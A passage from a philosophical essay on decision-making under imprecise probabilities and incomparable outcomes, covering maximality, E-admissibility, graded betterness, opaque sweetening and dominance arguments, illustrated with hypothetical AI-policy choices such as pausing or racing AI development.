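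1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible effects on the distant future.
2. The evidence about those effects is too poor to justify a single probability function, so a rational donor has a credal set.
3. The functions in the set differ so much that at least one gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. A donor should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set, as maximality requires.

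To support the first premise, Mogensen recounts a priest's story that the priest before him, Johann Kühberger, once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning. Small changes in extinction risk matter more for the argument than such freak events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, far more than any ordinary donation saves directly.

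The second and third premises depend on how hard it is to predict the side effects of bed nets. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, and there is evidence for both. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up invention, and either could slightly change the risk of extinction. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the third premise, because there is no accepted theory of how wide a credal set should be. He appeals instead to an intuition he expects most readers to share.

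He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. Its main attraction, which he takes from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, is that it does not impose a preference where there is none. If one acceptable function favours the nets and another favours the wishes, ranking the nets higher means ignoring a function the donor has accepted as reasonable. He grants that maximality has drawbacks, such as allowing an agent to turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain, but he finds no rival that is better overall.

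E-admissibility is the obvious stricter alternative to maximality, and one of Mogensen's objections to it is based on people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would bet on red over black, but on black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. The first preference makes sense only if the probability of black is below one third, and the second only if it is above. Mogensen counts it as an advantage of maximality that it permits this pattern. But each choice is between just two bets, and the two rules always permit the same options when there are only two, so the example gives little reason to prefer one rule to the other.

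Maximality and E-admissibility may give different verdicts on Make-A-Wish once the donor can choose other charities. Suppose bed nets look harmful on some function because they increase the population. A family planning charity probably does even better than Make-A-Wish on that function. If, on each function, some charity beats Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish is never best and E-admissibility forbids it, as it forbids Staged. Mogensen is not sure that effective alternatives of this kind exist.

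### From charities to an AI pause

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extends the argument in a series of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. One essay, *Should you go with your best guess?*, uses an AI pause as its example. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. But it might also come too early to help, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue. Someone who has weighed these possibilities may not be able to say whether a pause is more likely to lower or raise existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). If forced to guess, they would say "lower", but the guess would feel arbitrary.

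DiGiovanni uses a version of the small-improvement test to distinguish this state from believing that the two are equally likely. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the number rose to 40,000, the slight additional evidence would be enough to favor a pause for anyone who had thought the two possibilities exactly equally likely. For someone with no idea how to weigh the larger considerations, 6,000 more signatures should not be enough to decide. A set of probability functions can represent this attitude. The set's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, as DiGiovanni admits, but less so than a single number.

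The series then adds unawareness, meaning people have not thought of many of the ways their actions could turn out, or have thought of them only in rough outline. DiGiovanni's summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), concludes that an impartial comparison of consequences never justifies preferring one action to another. This goes well beyond Mogensen's claim about particular charities. If DiGiovanni is right, a government has no more reason on these grounds to choose Fast than Race.

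### Ordinary decisions

The argument is so general that it may permit too much. Suppose a vaccination programme saves 10,000 lives. At w = 0.5, one percentage point of lost potential is as bad as 500 million deaths, so increasing lost potential by one fifty-thousandth of a percentage point would offset the programme's benefit. If the expected increase is larger than that under even one acceptable probability function, perhaps through a long chain of economic and political effects, maximality permits the government to cancel the programme. The same reasoning applies to clean water, road safety and nearly everything else governments do.

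Maximality may even permit crossing the road without looking, since nobody knows how a narrow escape or a broken leg would alter the rest of a person's life. In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum discussion of that paper, one participant accepts the conclusion about long-run self-interest but holds that people have a simpler, common-sense reason not to wander into traffic. This is a fair reply for pedestrians, but it is harder for a health ministry to use because ministries are supposed to justify their programmes by their consequences.

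DiGiovanni answers that local and global choices differ in degree. People are ignorant about both, but much more severely about the impartial good, and only severe ignorance makes two options incomparable. If so, comparisons must begin to fail at some scale. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), suggests looking for that point by starting with a clear case, such as a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and adding realistic complications one at a time. Nobody has found it yet, and the vaccination example suggests that it comes early for anyone who counts every distant effect.

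The objection is therefore only partly about maximality. A donor with a single probability function would typically treat the unknown long-run effects as cancelling out and decide based on the lives saved. Mogensen regards that as false precision. For those who agree, the surprising verdict comes from requiring an act to be better over all of history, and DiGiovanni blames this requirement rather than the decision rule.

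### One dissenting function

Other critics accept imprecise probabilities but attack the rule itself. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's series, with Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton as judges. Magnus Vinding's essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* shared second place (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

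Vinding's main objection is that, under maximality, a single probability function can prevent an act from being required. Suppose a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone acts. Depending on the probability function, the expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, even if acting is much better in expectation on all but one of the functions. Slight new evidence could then raise the lowest estimate just above zero and make acting compulsory. It is odd that this evidence changes the verdict when the much stronger evidence already available did not.

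The same thing can happen with the five policies. Maximality forbids Race only because Fast is better than Race at every rate above 0.05, and all the acceptable rates are above 0.05. Suppose the government also accepted every rate down to 0.04. At 0.04, Race is better than Fast by 10 million deaths, so maximality would permit it. E-admissibility would permit it too, because Race has the lowest loss of all five policies at that rate. The veto is therefore no reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality.

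Defenders of maximality can question what it means for "most" of the functions to agree, since a credal set contains no weights and agents use one because they have no basis for weights. The share that agrees also depends on how the functions are written down. Fast beats Pause at every rate below one third, which is 58% of the range from 0.1 to 0.5. But the government could equally use 1/w, the number of percentage points of risk that are as bad as a billion deaths. That number runs from 2 to 10, and Fast beats Pause whenever it is above 3, which is 87.5% of the range. The reply works well against any objection based on counting. It is less effective against the torture case, where the verdict looks wrong because the possible benefit is so much larger than the possible harm.

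An entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) raises a similar objection about lost information. In its example, an agent thinks the probability that an AI pause lowers existential risk is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65, and can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. To make the example concrete, suppose that a pause either lowers or raises the risk by one unit. Supporting it is then worth 2p − 1 units, where p is the probability that it lowers the risk. Supporting is therefore worth between −0.1 and 0.3, opposing between −0.3 and 0.1, and doing nothing zero. Whichever two options we compare, each is better than the other on some acceptable probability, so maximality permits all three.

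Maximality would also permit all three options if the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.99. The agent's evidence favours a pause, but the rule makes no use of this. Still, the entry's claim that the agent is in the same position as someone who gives exactly even odds goes too far. At even odds, a small cost of campaigning would rule out supporting a pause, but with the interval it would not.

In an earlier discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant complained that a forecaster who offers a range of 10% to 40% should have combined the analysis into one figure. Another replied that this criticized imprecise beliefs, not maximality. That reply does not answer the pause example, because one can accept the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 and still think that where the interval lies should affect the choice.

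### Degrees of betterness

Vinding proposes that betterness should come in degrees. One option could then be somewhat better than another even when the functions disagree, and stronger evidence would raise the degree gradually. The essay's main example of such a rule, which builds on earlier work by Clifton, uses midpoints. Let M(A) be the midpoint between the lowest and highest expected values of option A, and let h(A) be half the distance between them. If A beats B on every function, A is fully better. Otherwise the degree to which A is better than B is

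CD(A, B) = (M(A) − M(B)) / (h(A) + h(B)),

and a negative result means that B is better. In the vaccination example, suppose the long-run effects lie anywhere between 100,000 lives lost and 100,000 saved. The total effect then runs from −90,000 to 110,000, and the programme is better than doing nothing to degree 0.1. Wider uncertainty about the future weakens the case for vaccination without removing it.

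The next table applies midpoints to the five policies. The last column divides each loss by w to convert it from deaths to percentage points of lost potential.

| Policy | Range of loss (billions of deaths) | Midpoint | Midpoint in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.80 to 5.00 | 3.40 | 14.0 |
| Pause | 3.20 to 4.00 | 3.60 | 20.0 |
| Race | 1.85 to 5.45 | 3.65 | 14.7 |
| Staged | 2.70 to 4.70 | 3.70 | 18.2 |
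| Ban | 4.10 to 4.50 | 4.30 | 25.0 |

Fast has the lowest midpoint, 3.4 against 3.6 for Pause. The half-widths are 1.6 and 0.4, so Fast is better than Pause to degree 0.2/2.0 = 0.1. A government following the midpoint rule would choose Fast, but with little confidence.

The last column shows a weakness in the rule. Pause ranks second when the unit is deaths and fourth when it is percentage points, even though the policies and the acceptable exchange rates are the same. With deaths as the unit, each loss is linear in w, so its midpoint is the loss at the middle of the range, where w = 0.3. With percentage points, the midpoint is the loss at the middle value of 1/w, which is 6, so w = 1/6. The rule therefore implicitly uses a single exchange rate that depends on the unit. The pause example does not have this problem, because there the probability is imprecise and the values are fixed.

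The rule also doesn't avoid sudden jumps entirely. In the original example, Fast is fully better than Race because it wins at every acceptable rate. If the lower end of the range falls just below 0.05, this is no longer true, and the degree to which Fast is better drops from 1 to about 0.06. Vinding considers removing the jump by dropping the clause about winning on every function. But then Fast would be better than Race only to degree 0.07 in the original example, even though no acceptable rate favours Race.

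### Replies from the judges

Clifton objects that the midpoint rule violates independence, the principle that adding or removing consequences shared by two options should not change which option is better. Vinding accepts that the rule violates this principle and illustrates the violation with four probability functions. Z stands for background consequences that are the same whichever option the agent chooses.

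| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A is better than B to degree 0.5 without the background Z, but B is better than A to the same degree when Z is added. Adding Z leaves the difference between A and B unchanged on every function, but it changes which functions produce the highest and lowest totals.

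Vinding replies that people should care about total outcomes, which the background affects, and that the order can flip only where maximality gives no ranking. This reply is hard to accept as an account of what makes one policy better than another. Z could describe events on the other side of the galaxy that no government can influence. Under the midpoint rule, a government would have to form a view about those events before choosing between two AI policies.

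Aldred and Tremlett quote Clifton's suggested repair, which takes the midpoint of the differences between two options instead of the difference between their midpoints. For A and B the differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the midpoint is zero with or without Z. This version satisfies independence but, as Clifton notes, can produce cycles. Suppose three options have expected values of (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) on three functions. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each time by a midpoint of 0.5. Clifton is not certain that graded betterness has to avoid cycles, but such a ranking doesn't help an agent who has to choose one of the three.

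Clifton's main concern is that graded rules would not guide action in practice, because the boundaries of a credal set are so fuzzy that often nobody could say which option is better even to some degree. The comparison of Pause and Fast supports this concern. If the highest acceptable exchange rate were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the midpoint of Pause would be 3.7 and that of Fast 3.8, and the rule would recommend Pause. It is hard to imagine an argument that would establish 0.5 as the limit rather than 0.6.

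Mogensen agrees that maximality's sensitivity to outliers and small updates is a real concern, but is unsure what it would mean for betterness to come in degrees. Whether A is at least as good as B seems to be a yes-or-no question, unless truth itself comes in degrees. Someone who shares Broome's view that gaps in the ranking are due to vagueness might welcome degrees of truth, since many philosophers already treat vague claims as true to a degree. The judges gave Vinding a prize but said the competition had not significantly changed their minds.

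### Doing well enough

Mogensen has also criticised the veto. He and the philosopher David Thorstad observe in a 2022 paper on long-term policy that rules such as maximality let a single member of the "credal committee" block a recommendation the others would make. They examine robust satisficing, which RAND Corporation researchers developed for planning when no single forecast is trustworthy. A planner first decides what result is good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest range of assumptions.

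For the five policies, suppose a loss of at most 4 billion deaths is good enough. Pause meets this standard at every acceptable exchange rate, Fast only up to w = 0.375 and Staged only up to 0.36, so the planner chooses Pause. With a stricter limit of 3.5 billion, Fast qualifies up to about 0.31 and Pause only up to 0.25, so the planner chooses Fast. With a looser limit of 4.5 billion, Pause and Ban both qualify at every acceptable rate, so the method permits Ban even though Pause is better at every one of them. A planner can avoid permitting Ban by first removing the policies that maximality forbids.

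The choice between Fast and Pause still depends on where the planner sets the limit. Some limits have independent support, such as the requirement that a dam withstand a certain flood, but a government has no similar basis for deciding how many billions of deaths are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the approach implicitly relies on probabilities, since identifying "the widest range of assumptions" requires some way to measure width. The difference between 58% and 87.5% in the comparison of Fast with Pause shows why that worry is serious.

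### Choosing among what remains

DiGiovanni answers the charge of permissiveness by using maximality only to rule out options that are worse than some alternative on every acceptable function. The agent then chooses among the rest for other moral reasons. They might refuse to violate people's rights, for example, or give priority to ending an atrocity that is happening now. On this view, the donor may still have good reason to buy bed nets, as long as the reason is not a forecast of their effect on all of history.

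This works well when the remaining options really are hard to compare, but badly in the torture case. There, a single function that ranks the options differently from all the others is enough to leave the choice open, and a trivial reason, such as saving the agent some trouble, could then settle it. DiGiovanni's approach therefore needs some limit on which reasons can settle a choice when the expected benefits are so lopsided.

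Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), the winning entry in the competition, argues that maximality forbids more than it seems to, because agents can flip coins to choose between options. A coin flip between Fast and Pause beats Staged by 200 million lives at every exchange rate. Similarly, for any option that is never best, some lottery is better, provided that the menu is finite and the credal set is closed and convex. A person who knows that an option is never best therefore knows that a better lottery is available, even without knowing which one. This would refute DiGiovanni's conclusion that no action is justifiably preferable to any other.

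Such options are hard to identify in real life. Thornley first argued that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is never best, because no amount of reflection could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that $5 might be exactly as good as those amounts, and Thornley conceded that the test fails. That leaves the direct question of whether careful reflection could ever lead someone to judge an option at least as good as every other, which is much harder to answer.

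Clifton raises a different problem. Before the flip, the government prefers flipping the coin to choosing Staged. Once the coin lands, the government must carry out either Fast or Pause, and it prefers neither to Staged. Clifton also thinks that being best on one function does little to support an action. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one acceptable function but terrible on another, on which it is best to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley allows other moral considerations to overrule an action's standing in such a case.

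## Gambles over outcomes that cannot be ranked

Philosophers disagree about whether a gamble, such as the coin flip between Fast and Pause, can be better than a sure thing when none of the gamble's possible results is better than the sure thing. The disagreement grew out of a smaller puzzle about a dollar.

### A dollar in a sealed box

Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced the puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. A fair coin toss has decided which of two prizes is in which of two sealed boxes. One prize is a ski holiday in the Alps, as in Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*. Suppose the other is a week at the beach, and the agent finds the two holidays incomparable, even when either one comes with an extra dollar. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

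| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Skiing | Beach |
| Right box | Beach + $1 | Skiing + $1 |

Arguably, a rational agent must take the right box, since it offers the same chances of the same holidays, plus a dollar. Suppose there were a third box that held skiing and a dollar if the coin landed heads, and the beach and a dollar if it landed tails. The third box would be better than the left one however the coin landed. It would differ from the right box only in which holiday goes with which side of the coin, and the agent does not care about that. So the right box should be better than the left one too.

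The opposing argument rests on comparing the boxes separately for each result of the coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing and the beach with a dollar, and the agent prefers neither. She also prefers neither if it landed tails. She therefore knows in advance that she would not prefer the right box if she could see inside both. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle behind this argument statewise maximality. A state is one way the world might turn out, such as the coin landing heads. If, in every state, an agent may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's result over another's, she may also rationally lack a preference for the first gamble over the second.

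Hare's agent chooses once and does not know what is in the boxes, unlike the agent in Bradley's *Pick the sugar*, who knows the contents and makes two choices in a row.

A dollar is easy to dismiss, but the same problem arises when lives are at stake. Suppose two laboratories are about to fail. One will release the pandemic that kills four billion people, and the other will release an AI system that takes control of the future. A government can shut only one, and it thinks each is equally likely to be the source of the pandemic. Shutting the left-hand laboratory would also free a rescue team to save a thousand people from a flood. If the pandemic and the takeover are incomparable, and remain so even if a thousand more people are saved in one of them, statewise maximality permits the government to shut the right-hand laboratory and let the thousand people drown, which is very hard to accept.

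### Stochastic dominance

One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. Each box gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as plain skiing, but only the right box gives any chance of something at least as good as skiing with a dollar. The same is true of the beach, so the right box dominates. The principle of stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer the dominating gamble. Bader argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that the principle holds even when some outcomes are incomparable.

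Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, credits the philosopher Jeffrey Russell in explaining why the usual definition of dominance needs a repair in such cases. Suppose one gamble gives slightly more than a two-thirds chance of two apples and two oranges, and otherwise nothing. Another gives a one-third chance each of two apples, two oranges, or all four pieces of fruit. By the usual definition the first gamble dominates, even though only the first can leave the agent with nothing. The repaired definition divides both gambles into matching slices of probability. One gamble dominates the other only if its result is at least as good in every matched pair and better in at least one. The right box passes this stricter test, because skiing with a dollar is paired with skiing, and the beach with a dollar is paired with the beach.

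Francis and Gustafsson reply to two defences of statewise maximality. The first is that an agent may defer to the attitudes she would have if she knew everything. They answer with a case in which an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet it may be irrational for her to bet. Defenders would have to explain why an agent may defer to her fully informed attitudes when she would lack a preference, but not in this case.

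The second defence is that the point of choosing well is to get outcomes one prefers, so a state in which neither result is preferable should count for neither gamble. Francis and Gustafsson show that this reasoning leads to cyclic preferences. Let A+ be an improved version of A, and let B be incomparable with both. Consider three gambles whose outcomes in three equally likely states are (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+). The first gamble is better than the second in one state and incomparable with it in the other two. The same is true of the second compared with the third, and of the third compared with the first. If states without a preference counted for nothing, the agent would therefore prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

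Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the agent should not care which side of the coin goes with which prize. Their example uses an apple, an orange and poison, but the argument works just as well with the catastrophes. Extinction is at least as bad as the pandemic or the takeover in both deaths and lost potential. The table shows four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
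|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pandemic | Takeover | Extinction |
| 2 | Extinction | Takeover | Pandemic |
| 3 | Takeover | Extinction | Pandemic |
| 4 | Takeover | Pandemic | Extinction |

Gambles 1 and 2 have the same result in state 2 and swap the pandemic and extinction between the other two states. Extinction is worse than the pandemic in every respect, so the two can be ranked, and the agent should be indifferent to the swap. The sure-thing principle allows her to ignore states in which two gambles have the same result, so she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 2. Similar swaps make her indifferent between 2 and 3 and between 3 and 4, so by transitivity she is indifferent between 1 and 4. Gambles 1 and 4 differ only by swapping the pandemic and the takeover, so she must also be indifferent to that swap, which is all the argument for the right box requires.

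A defender of statewise maximality could reject the sure-thing principle, but the flood example suggests that the conclusion is right anyway.

### Lederman's impossibility result

Someone who takes the dollar can still accept negative dominance, a weaker principle than statewise maximality. Under negative dominance, one gamble is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, whether or not the two outcomes occur in the same state. Skiing with a dollar is better than skiing, so negative dominance allows the right box to be better. If all outcomes can be ranked, hardly anyone would dispute the principle, because it then implies only that a gamble is no better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

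Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that the principle causes trouble when there are gaps in a person's preferences. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. An extra marble is worth as much to her whether she has few or many, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither seeks nor avoids risk. She cannot decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and would still be undecided if the offer were slightly better. The same is true of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman then offers her the Hard Game, in which a fair coin determines which of these two trades she makes. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift, but she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has.

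Lederman proves that three principles cannot all hold for Mira:

- Unidimensional expectations: a gamble that affects only her marbles, or only her matchsticks, is exactly as good as its average result.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
- Negative dominance.

In the proof, (4, −2) means that Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles.

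1. A coin flip between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is one between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By independence, a roll of a four-sided die with these four results is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Improve two of the results by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The new die roll is better than (0, 0).
3. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) have the same number of marbles, so a coin flip between them is as good as their average, (−2, 4). Likewise, a coin flip between (4, −4) and (4, 0) is as good as (4, −2).
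4. By independence, the improved die roll is therefore as good as a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.
5. So the Hard Game is better than (0, 0), although neither of its results is. This violates negative dominance.

Lederman shows that the result still holds if, instead of refusing every trade, Mira accepts sufficiently generous ones, as an agent with a limited range of exchange rates would. It also holds if extra marbles and matchsticks gradually lose their value.

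Unidimensional expectations conflicts with statewise maximality even without assuming independence. Suppose Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails in one gamble, and loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails in another. The matchstick gamble is worth nothing on average and the marble gamble is worth one marble, so unidimensional expectations implies that she should prefer the marble gamble. But she plausibly has no preference between the two gambles' results on heads or on tails, in which case statewise maximality permits her to choose the matchstick gamble.

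To defend negative dominance, Lederman imagines offering Mira three options: keep what she has, make one trade, or make the other. She has no preference among them. If the two trades were replaced with a coin flip between them and she then clearly preferred the flip to keeping what she has, it would be hard to explain why, since she does not enjoy coin flips for their own sake. Lederman also argues that averages leave out how gains and losses are combined. A game that wins four of both items on heads and loses two of both on tails has the same average as the Hard Game, but only in the Hard Game does every gain come with a loss of the other item.

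### The coin flip between Fast and Pause

The five policies can produce the same conflict if we treat each as a certain outcome. Suppose that a sure loss of 1% of humanity's potential is as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of losing all of it. Fast then means one billion premature deaths and the loss of 8% of humanity's potential, while Pause means three billion deaths and the loss of 2%. A fair coin flip between them has an expected loss of two billion deaths and 5% of humanity's potential, or 2 + 5w, compared with 2.2 + 5w for Staged.

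| Option | Loss at w = 0.1 | Loss at w = 1/3 | Loss at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.80 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| Pause | 3.20 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Coin flip | 2.50 | 3.67 | 4.50 |
| Staged | 2.70 | 3.87 | 4.70 |

The coin flip is better than Staged by 200 million deaths at every rate. But each of its results is worse than Staged at some acceptable rate, so neither is better than Staged. A government that compares gambles by their expected loss at every acceptable rate always satisfies independence, but here it violates negative dominance.

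In the dispute between maximality and E-admissibility, supporters of E-admissibility use the coin flip as a reason to forbid Staged. Anyone who accepts negative dominance must reject that argument, because on that principle the flip cannot be better than Staged, whatever the averages are.

Maximality permits Staged when Fast and Pause are also available, but forbids Staged when the only alternative is a coin flip between them. Lederman finds the same pattern bizarre in Mira's case. He notes that a rule like Levi's would remove the oddity, since it forbids keeping the marbles and matchsticks as they are even in the three-way choice. He rejects this solution because Mira may keep what she has when either trade is the only alternative. Supporters of condition γ make the same objection.

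E-admissibility does not remove the oddity in general, as the version of Staged with 1.9 billion deaths shows. E-admissibility permits this version alongside Fast and Pause. Its loss is 1.9 + 5w, which is 100 million deaths better than the coin flip at every rate. E-admissibility therefore forbids the flip in a choice between Staged and the flip, even though Staged is not better than either Fast or Pause. Negative dominance fails again, this time because a sure outcome is better than a gamble. Switching from maximality to E-admissibility therefore does not help a government keep both independence and negative dominance.

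### Share the Sugar

Economists and philosophers have disputed independence since the 1950s, so a believer in gaps might attribute the conflict to it. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) replaces independence with a weak form of ex ante Pareto, a kind of principle that judges gambles by each person's prospects before anyone knows the result. This version, called Personal Good, compares two gambles only if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both. One gamble is then better overall if it gives somebody a stochastically dominant prospect and gives everyone else a prospect at least as good as the other gamble does.

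Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and that an extra $1,000 in salary does not change this. A coin flip will decide the careers of two people, Ann and Ben.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Artist | Banker | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |
| Ben | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

In both lotteries, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of each career. Lottery 2 is better for Ann because she may get the extra money, and it is just as good for Ben. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better overall.

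Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two bankers or two artists, one of them slightly richer. Moving from an outcome of one lottery to an outcome of the other therefore means exchanging an artist's life for a banker's, or the reverse. If those lives are incomparable, the outcomes seem to be incomparable too, and a small raise should not change that. In that case, nothing Lottery 2 might produce is better than anything Lottery 1 might produce. By negative dominance, Lottery 2 therefore cannot be the better lottery, which contradicts Personal Good.

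Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability, and later retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. If artists' and bankers' lives could be ranked, at least one outcome of Lottery 2 would be better than an outcome of Lottery 1, and the conflict would disappear. The other premises are hard to deny for anyone who accepts incomparability. Personal Good is compatible with most attitudes to risk and any view about the value of existing, and the assumption about small raises is close to the definition of incomparability.

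The argument also applies to people who may never be born. Some philosophers believe that adding a person with a certain kind of life makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. If we replace the banker's life with never existing, this view conflicts with Personal Good and negative dominance in the same way. Much of lost potential consists of lives that never begin, so the result casts doubt on one of the main reasons for thinking that mass death and extinction are incomparable.

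Locating the gap in whole populations instead of single lives does not help either. Imagine two civilisations too far apart to affect each other. In one gamble, a coin toss decides which of them suffers the pandemic and which the takeover. In another, it decides which of the two disasters both suffer, with a thousand extra survivors if it is the pandemic. If exchanging one disaster for the other always makes outcomes incomparable, the same contradiction follows.

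### What it costs to escape

Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting negative dominance is the most natural response for someone who believes in gaps. Francis and Gustafsson give an everyday reason to reject it. A new employee can choose between a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both than the certain package offers. She might sensibly prefer the certain package to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's results.

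How bad it is to reject negative dominance depends on what gaps in the ranking are. If they are due to vagueness, as Broome thinks, it is definitely true that some result of the coin flip is better than Staged, although there is no fact about which one. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that a weaker principle, which requires only this, explains most of the appeal of negative dominance.

Someone who believes in hard gaps has to accept that the flip is better even though it is false that either of its results is better. Lederman calls this a fetish for the global features of gambles, while Francis and Gustafsson say negative dominance reflects an "overall-ranking fetish". Francis and Gustafsson seem to have the better case, since a government can prefer the flip just because it wants fewer deaths and no greater loss of potential. But the flip's 200 million fewer deaths is only an average. Compared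 with Staged, Fast saves 1.2 billion lives but loses another 3% of the future, while Pause leads to 800 million more deaths but saves 3% of the future. Averages are most reassuring when the same gamble comes up many times, and a government might choose its AI policy only once.

Rejecting independence lets us keep negative dominance but makes gambles harder to evaluate. Lederman proves that negative dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever all its outcomes can be ranked against one another. The Hard Game's outcomes cannot all be ranked, so Mira need not prefer it. However, this theory must reject some step of the proof. For instance, it may deny that the improved die roll is as good as the Hard Game, although each half of the die roll is exactly as good as one of the trades. Risk aversion is the usual justification for violating independence,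 but it does not apply to Mira. Lederman has no other explanation and is not convinced that rejecting independence is the right response.

For a government weighing deaths against lost potential, giving up independence would also undermine the use of a valuation set, because the theorem that represents incomplete preferences by a set of value functions assumes independence. Without it, a range of exchange rates could still rank settled outcomes but might not be enough to rank policies with uncertain results. Giving up independence also leaves the problem of Ann and Ben unresolved, because their case does not use it. Anyone who keeps both gaps and negative dominance must reject Personal Good as well.

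There are independent reasons to reject Personal Good. Egalitarians may prefer an even chance that everyone does well or everyone does badly to a gamble that always leaves one person ahead, even if each person's prospects are slightly better in the second. Tarsney and colleagues also describe a case with no upper limit on population. In each state, every group that exists has good lives except the newest, which has bad lives and outnumbers all the others combined by one. The probabilities of the states give everyone who might exist a two-thirds chance of a good life if they do exist. Reversing the good and bad lives lowers that chance to one-third, but makes the total positive in every state instead of negative. Personal Good favours the first gamble, whose total is certain to be negative. This is troubling for anyone who hopes for an enormous future. But negative dominance conflicts with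 Personal Good here even if all outcomes can be ranked, so the case shows that one of them fails but not which.

A government that rejects Personal Good would have to deny that Lottery 2 is better, even though it is better for Ann and no worse for Ben. This is a drawback in simple cases like this one, even though the principle does not apply to nearly all AI policy choices, because they change who will exist.

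Someone might hope to keep all the principles by pointing out that real policies are gambles, not settled outcomes. Fast leaves an 8% chance of losing the whole future. Even at w = 0.1, that loss is as bad as 10 billion deaths, so the government can rank every final result of the coin flip. One billion deaths with the future intact is best, three billion with the future intact is next, and the results with no future are worst. Fast might lead to the best of these, and Staged might lead to 2.2 billion deaths and no future, so negative dominance allows the coin flip to be better than Staged.

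That works for these final results but does not remove the conflict. Tarsney and colleagues prove that if all outcomes can be ranked, then so can all gambles with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. They assume Personal Good, stochastic dominance, transitivity, and that any large enough group of people could make an outcome just as good as a given one. They divide a gamble into equally likely states and replace the people in each state with different people whose lives make the outcome equally good. Then they move everyone into a single state, leaving the others empty. This changes nobody's prospects, so it does not change how good the gamble is. Comparing two gambles therefore reduces to comparing two huge populations. If Fast and Pause are incomparable as gambles, some pair of settled outcomes must be incomparable too, and the conflict returns there.

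The remaining option is to accept completeness. The government would then have to use a single exchange rate, but the argument gives it no way to find the right one. Fast is the best policy at w = 0.3 and Pause is the best at w = 0.35, so a choice affecting two billion lives and six percentage points of risk to the whole future would depend on a difference of 0.05 that nobody knows how to justify.

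Lederman regards the puzzle as only weak evidence for completeness. Everyone can rank bundles of dollar bills by their value, but it is much harder to say what a casino gamble is worth, and that difficulty casts no doubt on the ranking of the bundles. Similarly, awkward results about gambles may show little about whether one life or future is better than another. Tarsney and colleagues also take this point seriously, saying that it would be strange if principles about lotteries settled whether an artist's life is better than a banker's.

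## The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

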